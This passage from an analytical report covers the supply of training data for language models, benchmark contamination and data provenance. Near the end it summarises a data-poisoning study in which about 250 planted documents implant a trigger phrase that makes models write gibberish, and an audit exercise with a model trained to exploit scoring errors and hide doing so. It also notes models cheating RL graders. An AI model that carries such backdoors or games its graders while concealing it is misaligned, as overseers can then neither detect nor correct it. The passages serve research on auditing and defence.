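| Model | Date | Reported size (tokens) | Trend (tokens) |
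|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B (Meta) | April 2024 | 15 trillion | 13 trillion |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | September 2024 | 18 trillion | 18 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 15 trillion | 24 trillion |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | April 2025 | 30 trillion | 30 trillion |
| Qwen3 235B (Alibaba) | April 2025 | 36 trillion | 32 trillion |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | July 2025 | 16 trillion | 38 trillion |
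| GLM 4.5 (Zhipu AI) | August 2025 | 23 trillion | 41 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | first half of 2026 | 33 trillion | roughly 80 trillion |

The largest disclosed training sets followed the trend closely until April 2025, then stopped growing. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens are slightly fewer than Alibaba used about a year earlier, and well under half of what the trend predicts.

The table covers only companies that publish a number, and all the models in it are open-weight (anyone can download their parameters). Closed developers have more compute and may use much more text. For Grok 4, the middle estimate of 36 trillion distinct tokens is almost on the trend for July 2025, but the range of 11 to 120 trillion also allows for values well below or well above it.

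Some of the sizes may also mix kinds of data. Llama 4 handles images as well as text, so its 30 trillion tokens are probably not all text. DeepSeek added what The Decoder calls agentic data late in pre-training, some of which a model may have produced.

Individual developers were still increasing their token counts. DeepSeek went from 14.8 trillion tokens for V3 to 33 trillion for V4-Pro in a year and a half or less, and Meta doubled its count between Llama 3 and Llama 4. A plateau in the largest count is weaker evidence of a limit when other developers are catching up than when their counts have also stopped growing.

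If the trend in dataset size resumes from 33 trillion tokens in the first half of 2026, the stock of text will last until about the end of 2028, a year later than originally calculated. The past two years suggest slower growth. Training datasets grew by a factor of about 1.5 a year between Llama 3, with 15 trillion tokens, and V4-Pro, with 33 trillion. At that rate, the stock would last until 2032, the last year of the published range.

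Epoch AI gives a faster rate on the same page as its list, 3.7 times a year for language datasets. At that rate, the full-use date would have been in the summer of 2026. But the list goes back to 2010, when some training sets had fewer than 10 million words, so a single rate for the whole period is a poor guide to the last two years. The list also seems to switch from words to tokens partway. Its figure for GPT-3 is 370 billion, about three-quarters of the model's 499 billion tokens, while its figure for Llama 3.1 405B is the full token count. The switch exaggerates growth by only about a third in total, so it doesn't account for the difference between 2.4 and 3.7.

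Epoch AI's entry for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from August 2025, would change the forecast if it were right. It lists 150 trillion tokens, half of the effective stock, while the smaller model released the same day is listed at 23 trillion. Dividing the listed training compute by 150 trillion tokens, at 6 FLOP per parameter per token, gives about 5 billion active parameters. That is plausible for a very sparse model, so someone may have worked out the token count from the compute. Even if 150 trillion is correct, it would include every token processed, and many of those could be repeated or synthetic.

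The 2028 forecast still seems to be the latest version. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* findings from September to November 2026 cover chips, benchmarks and the use of AI in research, but not dataset sizes.

### Scarcity or a change in spending

The simplest explanation for slower growth would be that developers can't find more text worth training on. They may instead have found a better use for their money. OpenAI's 2025 models are the most discussed case.

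Each numbered GPT model had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training to continue that trend. By the standard formula, that much compute corresponds to about 58 trillion tokens. Instead, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier in 2025.

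Epoch AI attributes the drop to post-training becoming a cheaper way to improve models. After the post-training advances of September 2024, tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. In Epoch's rough illustration, an older recipe might spend $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training, while the new methods could match its performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. OpenAI was also in a hurry because Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding, and applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken too long.

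By the formula, a tenfold cut in pre-training compute reduces the number of tokens by a factor of about 3.2. If every developer made that cut once and then returned to the old growth rate, the text would be fully used about 1.3 years later. The delay wouldn't repeat, because a developer can make the easy switch only once. Epoch AI thought that post-training couldn't keep growing at its current pace for much more than a year, after which training compute would start rising again and GPT-6 would probably use more than GPT-4.5. It also said that a shortage of good pre-training data could hinder this growth.

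That prediction is hard to check. If training compute grew fivefold a year, the largest training run would have reached about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The largest known run is still Grok 4's, from July 2025.

Chip sales also point to slower growth in compute than Villalobos and colleagues projected. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the compute used in the largest training runs grew only that fast, compute-optimal datasets would grow by a factor of 1.6 a year, from the 41 trillion tokens the formula gives for Grok 4 to 300 trillion in late 2029. Developers could increase training compute faster than chip sales for a while by giving a single run a larger share of their chips. They may have room to do so, since Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient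 updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments, not to training runs or serving customers.

The best models are also not always the largest. According to Epoch AI, most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times its training compute. By the formula, that means less than 1.7 times the tokens over the whole period. The fivefold annual growth describes the biggest runs, and some of those, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, didn't clearly beat smaller competitors. So one very large run may be able to use all the text years before leading models do.

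The number of training tokens per parameter is another test of whether text is running short. A developer with plenty of chips and too little text would build bigger models without adding tokens, so the ratio would fall. At DeepSeek it has barely fallen. According to DeepSeek, V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active for each token. Its 33 trillion training tokens come to about 21 per parameter, compared with 22 for V3. They come to about 670 per active parameter, compared with 400 for V3, so V4-Pro was trained on more text relative to the computation it does.

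Other details contradict the second projection's assumption that token counts follow compute. DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Flash, a much smaller model with 13 billion active parameters, on nearly the same amount of text as V4-Pro. Llama 3, Llama 4 and Qwen3 each have one token count for several sizes of model. Llama 3.1 405B used about eight times as much compute as Qwen3 235B but less than half as many tokens. Developers now seem to build one large dataset and train a whole family of models on it, so the size of the dataset they could assemble limits the token count. Only they know whether they stopped at 30-odd trillion tokens because the next trillion was worse or because it wasn't worth the trouble.

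DeepSeek's new sources for V4 suggest that easily collected text has become less attractive. According to The Decoder, the team concentrated on more languages, scientific papers and technical reports, and filtered out web pages that looked mass-produced or machine-generated. A developer might do this purely for quality, but might also do it after using up most of the good English text on the web.

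On the evidence so far, changes in spending explain most of the slowdown at OpenAI, where compute fell and the amount of training text probably fell with it. For the open-weight developers, a partial shortage of good text is a reasonable second cause. They are unlikely to have reached the full use of text forecast for 2028, because their largest training sets hold about a third of the roughly 100 trillion distinct tokens that Villalobos and colleagues consider usable.

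### The claim that data has peaked

In December 2024, Ilya Sutskever told the NeurIPS machine learning conference that the field had reached "peak data". He had defended OpenAI's secrecy about data in 2023 and had since left the company. He argued that computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet, and he compared its text to a fossil fuel. He concluded that pre-training as people then practised it would end, and suggested that agents, synthetic data and models that reason for longer might take its place.

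His premise is sound. Villalobos and colleagues also think that the web's text grows by no more than 10% a year, far more slowly than training sets grew. Sutskever worked at a frontier developer until 2024, so he may also have known of undisclosed training sets larger than any on the public record. The usable stock could be much smaller than the central estimate. If only 7% of the indexed web is worth keeping, as FineWeb suggests, the stock is about 36 trillion distinct tokens, which is the size of Qwen3's training set and close to where disclosed sizes stopped growing.

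The timing fits less well. When he spoke, the largest sets disclosed by open developers held 15 to 18 trillion tokens, and within five months Alibaba and Meta had reported sets about twice as large. He may have meant that the end was near, not that it had arrived, but a claim that data has peaked should hold for more than a few months. The fossil fuel comparison is misleading in one respect, because the next model can train on all the same text. He also had a commercial interest in the idea that the field needed new methods, because he had recently founded a company.

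His critics mostly reply that pre-training still works. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow measured how benchmark scores rose with pre-training compute across eight Llama 3 models of 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, which Meta released within eight months. GPT-4.5 matched or beat the scores predicted by extending that relationship from GPT-4. tmychow attributes the smaller models that followed to researchers finding far cheaper ways to improve performance elsewhere in training.

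This is good evidence that larger models still improve, but weaker evidence about the effect of adding text. Meta trained the 8-billion and 405-billion models on about the same 15 trillion tokens, so much of the measured gain came from adding parameters, not text. The extrapolation also depends on how much compute GPT-4.5 used, which OpenAI hasn't published. tmychow puts it at ten times GPT-4's, while Epoch AI's estimates imply about three times. A comparison with two Chinese models in the forum post *How to update if pre-training is dead* implies 3 to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 14 to 29 times GPT-4's. These estimates correspond to 15 trillion to 45 trillion tokens, which would put GPT-4.5 anywhere from well below the trend to well above it.

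GPT-4.5 can be on trend and still have been a disappointment. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI thought the model was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, and that this was "a big disaster" from OpenAI's perspective. Sutskever and his critics could each be partly right. More pre-training still produces a better model, but in 2025 it was a poor use of additional money, and both points can hold even if the text has not run out.

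If the text runs out, progress from pre-training would slow gradually instead of stopping at once. Villalobos and colleagues modelled a developer who has a fixed 300 trillion tokens and keeps adding parameters, which they call undertraining. The model keeps improving until its gains match those from up to 100 times more compute-optimal scaling. Reaching that point takes 100 to 1,000 times more compute, and they estimate this could sustain slowing progress for another three to six years.

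## Counting the data beyond public human text

The 2028 forecast covers only public text that people wrote. Developers could also train on private messages, pictures, recordings, writing they pay for and text from their own models. Each source would delay the date of full use by an amount that depends on how many tokens it holds and how useful those tokens are compared with web text.

Suppose a source holds *X* trillion tokens, and each does *w* times as much for a language model as a token of web text. Adding it to the 510 trillion tokens of the indexed web, with training sets growing by 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, gives:

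delay in years = log₁₀((510 + *w* × *X*) / 510) / 0.38

The formula assumes that developers would filter and repeat the new material as they do web text. The table applies the formula to rough size estimates from Villalobos and colleagues. The audio figure comes from a later Epoch AI analysis of whether AI training can keep growing until 2030.

| Source | Tokens | Delay if worth as much as web text | Delay if worth a tenth as much |
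|---|---|---|---|
| Closed social platforms | about 1,000 trillion | 15 months | 2 to 3 months |
| Instant messages | about 1,000 trillion | 15 months | 2 to 3 months |
| Email (one year) | 625 trillion | 11 months | under 2 months |
| Images | 300 trillion | 6 months | under 1 month |
| Video | 1,350 trillion | 18 months | 3 months |
| Audio | 50 to 100 trillion | 1 to 2 months | about a week |
| All of these | about 4,350 trillion | 31 months | 8 months |

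### Private, licensed and user text

The estimate for closed platforms, such as Facebook and Instagram, is very rough. Villalobos and colleagues scaled up figures for single platforms, and the results differ by a factor of more than 20, with a geometric mean of 760 trillion tokens.

The estimate for instant messages starts from the 100 billion messages a day that Meta's apps carried in 2020 and an average WhatsApp message of 5.66 words. It converts the word count to 4.5 tokens per message, or 165 trillion tokens a year, apparently by multiplying by 0.8 words per token instead of dividing. Dividing gives about 7 tokens per message and 260 trillion a year, which would make the stock more than 50% larger.

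The researchers add both stores to a high estimate for the indexed web and get 3,000 trillion tokens and a delay of about a year and a half. The formula above gives 1.8 years because it starts from the lower central estimate.

Either figure is close to a best case. The researchers expect social media posts to be much worse training text than web pages, and say little is known about the quality of messages. The data is also split among rival companies. Facebook's posts and comments come to about 100 trillion tokens, which would delay the date by less than three months even if counted at full value. Meta could gain over a year by adding its messaging apps, but a service with end-to-end encryption can't read its users' messages.

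Villalobos and colleagues call training on private text, such as emails and text messages, a "grave violation" of users' privacy, because people shared it without expecting a company to use it that way. A stranger might also get a model to reproduce someone's address or medical history. They think these risks may outweigh the benefits. Fortune (2024), covering their forecast, still expected a shortage of new public writing to put pressure on companies to use private text.

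Licensed archives raise fewer objections but probably hold far less text. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's agreements with Stack Overflow, The Atlantic, TIME and Vox Media, and Fortune mentions deals for Reddit posts. Much of this text is already on the public web, so a licence lets a developer use it but doesn't add to the stock. For scale, the 10.8 million works in the publishers' case against OpenAI would contain 11 billion tokens at about 1,000 tokens each, or 0.01% of the 102 trillion distinct tokens that the forecast counts as usable. Licences matter more for quality, since Epoch AI expects copyright restrictions to affect books and reputable news outlets most.

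Chatbot conversations would also add little. Anthropic includes those it flags for breaking its rules, but does not say how much text this adds. If OpenAI's users typed a tenth as much as its models reportedly wrote in early 2024, which is only a guess, they produced about 4.6 trillion tokens a year. Even if all of that text were worth keeping, it would delay the forecast date by less than three weeks. The conversations are probably more useful in post-training, because they show what people ask for and where the answers fail.

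### Images, video and audio

Comparing pictures with text requires an estimate of how many tokens a picture is worth. One study found that an image holds at least as much information as about three tokens of text, while the software that prepares images for models often uses hundreds of tokens per image. Villalobos and colleagues chose a middle value of 30. They multiplied it by the number of photographs people take in ten years, at a couple of trillion a year, and got a few hundred trillion tokens. This total includes many photographs that never reach the public web.

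People upload over 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, or about 1 trillion seconds a year. The researchers treat each second as one image, count ten years of uploads, and divide by YouTube's 7% share of internet traffic to include other sites. At 30 tokens a second, this gives over 4,000 trillion tokens. Their published figure of 1,350 trillion matches 10 tokens a second, so either their calculation or their description of it is wrong.

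Epoch AI's later analysis assumes that the internet has about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, each worth 22 tokens. Together they would add roughly 400 trillion tokens, a quarter of the earlier total, and delay the projected data shortage by about eight months. But Epoch AI also mentions a model, Chameleon-34B, that uses 1,024 tokens per image. At that rate, the same images and video would come to 20,000 trillion tokens, more than 300 times the 60 trillion they would come to at three tokens each.

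Any such conversion is doubtful because it measures how compactly software can store a picture, which is a poor guide to what a language model learns from it. A million photographs of beaches contain many tokens but teach a model almost nothing about contract law. Transcripts avoid this problem but would add little text. People speak at no more than 4 or 5 tokens a second, so 10 trillion seconds of video would yield at most 50 trillion tokens, enough to delay a data shortage by little more than a month. Epoch AI cites evidence that models trained on both speech and text can outperform those trained on only one, but considers the research too scarce to be sure that such gains would be useful.

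Epoch AI estimates that developers will have 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion effective tokens by 2030 across text, images, video and audio, though the same page also gives the range as 450 trillion to 23,000 trillion. The low end is not far above the 306 trillion for text alone.

Epoch AI's high estimate starts with 2,000 trillion tokens of text and 4,000 trillion of images and video. It assumes that this stock doubles by 2030, that filters remove 80% of it, and that developers train on the rest ten times, which gives 24,000 trillion. This total counts ten passes as ten times the data, but at the average values Chai and Xiong measured, ten passes are worth only about 5.5 times the data, which would cut the total to about 13,000 trillion.

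Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* suggests that images, video and audio might multiply the public stock of data by ten or more. This would delay full use of the stock by about 2.6 years, if the extra data improves valuable abilities as much as text does. The report also says public text could run out before 2027, earlier than the central forecast.

Scientific instruments produce even more data. Villalobos and colleagues estimate the stock of astronomy and genomics data at roughly a million trillion tokens, but these data are very repetitive and noisy, and nobody knows whether training on them would help a model write.

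### Paid writing

Developers could also pay people to write new text. Villalobos and colleagues consider a scenario in which 10 million people type 40 words a minute for 8 hours a day. In a year they would produce 70 trillion words, or about 88 trillion tokens, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. This assumes that they type every day of the year without pausing to think. At $10 an hour, the wages alone would be about $290 billion, or $3,300 per million tokens.

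A developer would keep nearly all of this text, so it should be compared with the 102 trillion usable tokens. On that basis, one year of it would delay the full-use date by over eight months. The next year's text would delay it by less, because training sets would have grown.

Developers pay for small amounts of expert work. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI paid former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples. The essay argues that this method draws on skills people already have, so it becomes less useful once models surpass the experts.

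### Text that models write

Generated text is plentiful. In early 2024, OpenAI's models alone were reportedly writing nearly half as many tokens a year as the whole usable stock of human text contains. Its value depends on how developers make it, and they have three main methods:

- **Rewriting:** A model restates a web page in clear prose or as questions and answers. The facts come from the page, so this can rescue text that filters would discard, such as the amateur mechanic's chatty advice on bicycle gears.
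- **Generated textbooks:** A model receives a topic and writes a chapter on it. Most of the facts come from what the model learned in its own training.
- **Problems with checkable answers:** A model writes many solutions to a problem, and software keeps those that pass a test, such as code that runs correctly.

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues compared the first two methods by training over 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters. They mixed generated text with Common Crawl text in different proportions and measured the models' loss on unseen text.

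| Training mix | Result compared with Common Crawl alone |
|---|---|
| All rewritten pages | no better |
| One-third rewritten pages | same loss 5 to 10 times faster, with large amounts of text |
| All textbooks | clearly worse |
| One-third textbooks | better after about 20 billion tokens |
| Two-thirds textbooks | worse |

In a finer search, the best share of rewritten text settled at about 30%. Nemotron-CC is also about 30% synthetic. The best share of textbooks was often below 5% for small runs and rose with scale.

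If 30% is a general limit, a developer can expand its human text by a factor of only 1.43, which would delay the date by about five months. If a fivefold to tenfold gain held at the scale of the largest models, the delay would be 1.8 to 2.6 years. The five-month delay is more plausible. Kang and colleagues used unfiltered Common Crawl text as their baseline, so some of the gain may come from cleaning that a good filter would do anyway. They also found that synthetic text became less helpful as models grew, and their largest runs used only 200 billion tokens.

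Using larger models to generate training text may help only up to a point. Text rewritten by an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was more useful than text from a 3-billion-parameter version, but a 70-billion-parameter version did no better than the 8-billion one. The tests used small models trained for only 5 billion tokens, so the result might not hold for larger trained models.

Developers already rewrite pages at scale for training data. *BeyondWeb* (2025), a paper on synthetic pre-training data, names xAI and the team behind Kimi among those spending heavily on this. A reported dataset size may therefore count some pages twice, in original and rewritten form.

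Generating data from checkable problems could expand the supply much further, but it takes a lot of compute. Epoch AI considers a developer that wants to train a model with ten times the compute of its current one. Step-by-step reasoning uses ten times as much compute per answer, but raises the current model's output to roughly the quality of the larger model. If the new model has *N* parameters and needs *D* training tokens, the current model has *N*/√10 parameters, assuming compute-optimal training. Generating the tokens takes 2 × (*N*/√10) × 10 × *D*, or about 6.3 × *N* × *D* FLOP. Training on them takes 6 × *N* × *D* FLOP, so generating the data roughly doubles the total compute.

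If training compute grows fivefold a year, doubling the compute a model needs delays a developer by only about five months. If synthetic data worked for every kind of text, the date when developers run out of public human text would no longer matter. Epoch AI left synthetic data out of its estimate for 2030 because the evidence was mixed and nobody had shown that it works for pre-training the largest models.

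### Model collapse

In 2023, Shumailov and colleagues described how models get worse when each generation trains on the output of the last, a process known as model collapse. Suppose an unusual word appears in one of every 10,000 documents, and a model that imitates them perfectly writes 10,000 new ones. There is about a 37% chance that none of them contains the word. If none does, and the next model trains only on those documents, it will never see the word. Later generations will lose more words in the same way, and the output becomes more uniform and less like human writing.

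Villalobos and colleagues cite several groups, including Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), for the reply that mixing human and generated text reduces the problem. In the example, the word can't disappear if every model also trains on the original documents. If four generations each add as much text as there was originally, the word's frequency falls to a fifth of its original level at worst.

The two results apply to different situations. Collapse is a danger when generated text replaces human text, but much less so when developers keep the human text and add generated text to it. Developers that hold old web crawls can keep training on them. The risk is greater for recent subjects, because some of the pages about them may be AI-written.

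Dohmatob and colleagues go further, claiming that as little as 1% synthetic data can cause collapse. Kang and colleagues point out that the theory relies on simplified statistical models and that the language experiment used a small model and simple stories. In their own tests, rewritten text caused no such damage, but synthetic textbooks raised the loss much as the theory predicts. Rewritten text may do less harm because it keeps much of the human original. However, Kang and colleagues tested only one generation, so their results don't cover the effects of several rounds.

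### Practice on checkable tasks

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. The developer needs a task, such as fixing a bug in a program, and a way to grade the result, such as a set of tests. The developer doesn't need a written solution, as a speaker named Brown explained at a 2025 AI Engineer conference.

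Generating training data can take very little human text. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek's R1 learned to reason from tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems, which led to trillions of generated tokens, or roughly 100,000 for every human token.

Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* illustrates the cost of generating tokens in RL training. If a model makes 64 attempts at a task, each 500,000 tokens long, at $15 per million tokens, one task costs $480 per training run. At that rate, a trillion generated tokens would require only about 31,000 tasks. Mechanize uses these figures to argue that developers should buy better tasks, which it sells.

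The difficulty of grading is the main limit on the supply of good reinforcement learning tasks. People who work on these tasks told Epoch AI that models find ways to cheat the graders, and that preventing this takes many rounds of revision. They also found it hard to add task builders without lowering quality. The newsletter SemiAnalysis reports that reinforcement learning works best on tasks with clearly right or wrong answers, as in mathematics and code. Reliable graders are much harder to write for tasks such as composing a eulogy.

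Developers also need many different tasks. Mechanize says that a typical run uses each task only a couple of times, and Forethought notes that skills learned this way still transfer poorly to other work. SemiAnalysis counts over 35 companies that sell practice environments. Some sell copies of websites such as DoorDash for about $20,000 each, and OpenAI has bought hundreds.

Reinforcement learning can reduce demand for text, although it doesn't add to the stock. If developers moved half of their pre-training compute to reinforcement learning, they would reach full use of the stock about five months later than otherwise.

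### Tracing where the data came from

All of these sources make the origin of training data harder to trace. A page from Common Crawl has an address and a date, so anyone with a list of the crawls a developer used can look it up. To trace a rewritten page, someone would need to know the original page, the model that rewrote it and the instructions it received. Rewriting can also remove all of an author's original sentences, so she may not find her work by searching for them. The rewriting model may also have added facts from its own training data, which can't be traced further if its developer keeps that data secret.

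Private sources are no easier to trace. Anthropic's privacy notice lists "non-public datasets obtained from businesses" and data the company generates internally, but gives no names. Publishing users' conversations for outsiders to check would expose the users. According to the notice, Anthropic may reuse the same material to train later models, so one undocumented source can affect several generations of models.

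The origins of practice tasks can also be hard to trace. DoorDash could search every Common Crawl snapshot without learning that a contractor had copied its website for a model to practise on.

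## What researchers cannot check without the training data

Missing records of where training text came from also hinder ordinary scientific work. When a model solves a hard problem, researchers want to know whether it worked out the answer or was trained on it. They also want to find the text that caused a model to behave strangely. For closed models, they have to rely on substitutes for the training data, some of which work much better than others.

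### How a leaked test inflates a score

Researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. If some of those questions or answers were in the training set (contamination), a model can get them right from memory. Suppose a model has the skill to solve a share *a* of a test, a share *k* of the questions leaked, and the model remembers every leaked answer. Its score is then:

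score = *a* + *k* × (1 − *a*)

If the model can solve 60% of the questions and a fifth of them leaked, it scores 68%. A model that can solve 90% gains only 2 points from the same leak, because it would have answered most of the leaked questions correctly anyway. So a leak can make the gap between a weak model and a strong one look smaller than it is.

Anyone who has the training set can search it for a benchmark's questions, as OpenAI did for GPT-3. Without it, a tester has to question the model. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes such an audit. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bugs from public Python projects. A model receives the bug report and the code, and its fix must pass tests that it can't see.

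OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every bug for up to 15 turns. For some bugs, all three reproduced the original programmer's fix or exact details of the task description. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's reference number. This is the most convincing example because GPT-5 had seen the correct fixes and could have given hints in its other questions, although OpenAI checked for this.

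In another of OpenAI's examples, GPT-5.2's reasoning drew on the release notes of a later version of the software. The task was one of 31 that the model solved and that OpenAI considered almost impossible. This example is harder to classify because release notes aren't part of the test and a human programmer could have read them too. Searching the training set for the test's wording would miss a leak like this.

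OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 bugs each model could reproduce, or how many points the leak added to its score. OpenAI's engineers also reviewed 138 problems that its o3 model often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of them would score at most 84%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%. Most further gains would have had to come from lucky guesses or memory, so OpenAI stopped reporting the score.

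### Measuring the effect of a leak

Researchers can measure how much leaked test problems raise a model's scores by adding the problems to its training data themselves. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on text that contained up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. Scores changed little with up to about 10 copies but jumped at around 100. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the scores fell back to those of a model trained without the test.

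These were extreme amounts. A hundred copies of MATH come to about 140 million tokens, a fifth of the smallest model's training text and 2% of the largest's.

Rewording doesn't always expose a leak. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) wrote new programming tasks that nobody could solve without a private fact, then trained two versions of each model on opposite halves of the facts, so every task was familiar to one version and new to the other. Exposure raised scores by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, and most of the gain remained after rewording. The results probably differ because Singh's models had to recall one short fact, while Schaeffer's had to write out a whole solution from memory.

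Benchmark leaks in post-training can raise scores just as much. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers trained a model on 10,000 clean examples mixed with three copies each of six benchmarks. It averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for a model trained on 15,000 clean examples.

Leaked test questions may affect a model's ranking less than its score. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared 47 downloadable models on original and paraphrased questions from four benchmarks and found almost identical rankings, with a correlation of 0.997. The method can detect cheating, because a model deliberately given the answers to a mathematics test fell 17 places when the questions changed.

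Xiao and Cheng measured every model against a version of Llama 2 that they assumed had not seen the test questions, but Meta hasn't published Llama 2's training data. If all the models, including Llama 2, had seen the same questions, the comparison would not reveal it. The result is reassuring for someone choosing between models, but it helps much less when the score itself matters, as it does for OpenAI, which uses coding tests to judge whether a model's abilities are becoming dangerous.

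Xiao and Cheng first tried a simpler method, comparing models released before a benchmark with models released after it. For 9 of the 11 benchmarks in one collection, there was no older model to compare. With open training data, they could have sorted the models by whether the test was in that data.

### Private and dated tests

Test makers can avoid the problem by keeping their questions secret or replacing them often. For GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the answers, which is expensive. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench keep adding new questions, so testers can choose to use only the ones written after a model's training data ended.

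Both remedies still require some trust in the developer. A dated test needs an accurate cutoff date, and OpenAI's wording for GPT-6 Astra doesn't quite rule out data collected after the date it gives. Running a secret test on the developer's servers lets the developer keep the questions, unless it agrees not to.

Keeping a test private also makes its mistakes harder to find. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified because the same probing found fewer leaks there and no model could reproduce a complete fix. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. If a private test had as many faults, few people could find them.

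*Gaperon* (2025), on a family of open French and English models, points out that outsiders must take it on trust that closed developers keep tests out of their training data. Gaperon's developers deliberately mixed test questions into the last stage of training. Scores rose, but by less and less as the share of test questions grew.

### Learning or recall

For a fully open model, anyone can look up where a sentence may have come from. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches the complete training data of the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, about 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool sorts every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows it, like an index that lists every phrase in a book. For each position in a model's answer, it can then find the longest run of words that also appears in the data without reading all of the data. It keeps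 the longest and rarest matches and shows the documents that contain them, usually in under five seconds.

In one case, an OLMo model correctly solved a problem from a 2024 mathematics competition. The tool showed that one step of the calculation appeared word for word in the post-training data. The model may still have worked out which step to use, but it probably didn't have to do the arithmetic.

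Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that a document caused the answer. The tool also misses text the model has changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming a program's variables breaks up the matches, so the tool scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method at finding the true source of passages longer than 15 tokens.

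Nobody outside the company can run this search on a closed model's training data. An outsider could search Common Crawl instead, but a match there wouldn't prove that the developer had kept the page, and finding no match wouldn't rule out a source in private or synthetic text. The tests of membership and reproduction described earlier can sometimes show that a famous passage was in the data. Someone claiming that a model had an original thought would need to show that the idea was missing from the data, which these tests can't do.

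The developer could run the search itself. Liu and colleagues keep their index on 40 terabytes of disks. At the same ratio of storage to tokens, an index of 36 trillion tokens, the middle estimate for Grok 4, would need about 310 terabytes. That storage would cost little compared with training such a model.

### What taught the model to do this?

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many documents someone would have to plant in training data to change a model's behaviour. They trained 72 models, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data that included a small number of documents designed to make the model write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in the prompt. About 250 documents were enough at every size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as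 the smallest. For the largest models, the planted text was 0.00016% of the training tokens.

Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to attack. Anthropic, which took part in the study, cautions that the finding may not hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, which is harder to implant. In a related experiment by Souly and colleagues, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

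An outsider running the usual tests on one of these models would find nothing wrong, because it behaves normally until someone uses the phrase. Having the training data would help little at this stage, because the same 250 documents would make up one token in 86 million in a training set of 36 trillion tokens. But once an accident had revealed the phrase, a search of the data could find every document containing it within seconds, and perhaps who published them. Without the data, outsiders could confirm that the model misbehaves but could not find the documents that caused it.

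Anthropic has tested how much access to training data helps investigators. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an exercise in which one team trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit supposed errors in the software that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. For instance, the model put chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong, because it had learned from its training data that chocolate raised its score. Four other teams then tried to explain the odd behaviour.

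Three teams succeeded, each by finding the few training documents that described the errors. The fourth team had no access to the data and failed. It also couldn't examine the model's internal workings, so access to the data may not fully explain the difference. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and notes that real problems may not stem from a small set of documents. Still, searching the data for a plain description of unwanted AI behaviour was enough to find the crucial documents.

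### Whether findings on open models transfer

Researchers who cannot see a closed model's training data usually study an open model and assume that closed ones are similar. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption about as thoroughly as outsiders can. They found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open dataset made from Common Crawl, shared long passages with text that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. Among documents mentioning certain political leaders and institutions, the share was almost 24%.

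The researchers then gave an open model, Llama 2 13B, extra training on state-scripted news. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. They also looked for signs of the same influence in closed models. Commercial models could complete 3% to 10% of distinctive state-media phrases from their first ten words. In 75% of comparisons, human judges found GPT-3.5's answers about China more favourable when the question was in Chinese.

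The evidence fits together well, although the closed models might differ between languages simply because Chinese writers tend to see China more favourably than English writers do. Waight and colleagues say they can't know how closely their training experiment resembles what companies do. One of them, Messing, later repeated the phrase test on newer models and found much higher completion rates. That could mean that the newer models were trained on more state media, or that they memorise more of everything.

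Researchers can measure how much state media a training dataset contains when the data is open. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) counts state media articles in FineWeb's web data and finds that they make up as much as 17.8% of the Uyghur text. Outside researchers cannot check whether a closed developer's filters would raise or lower that share.
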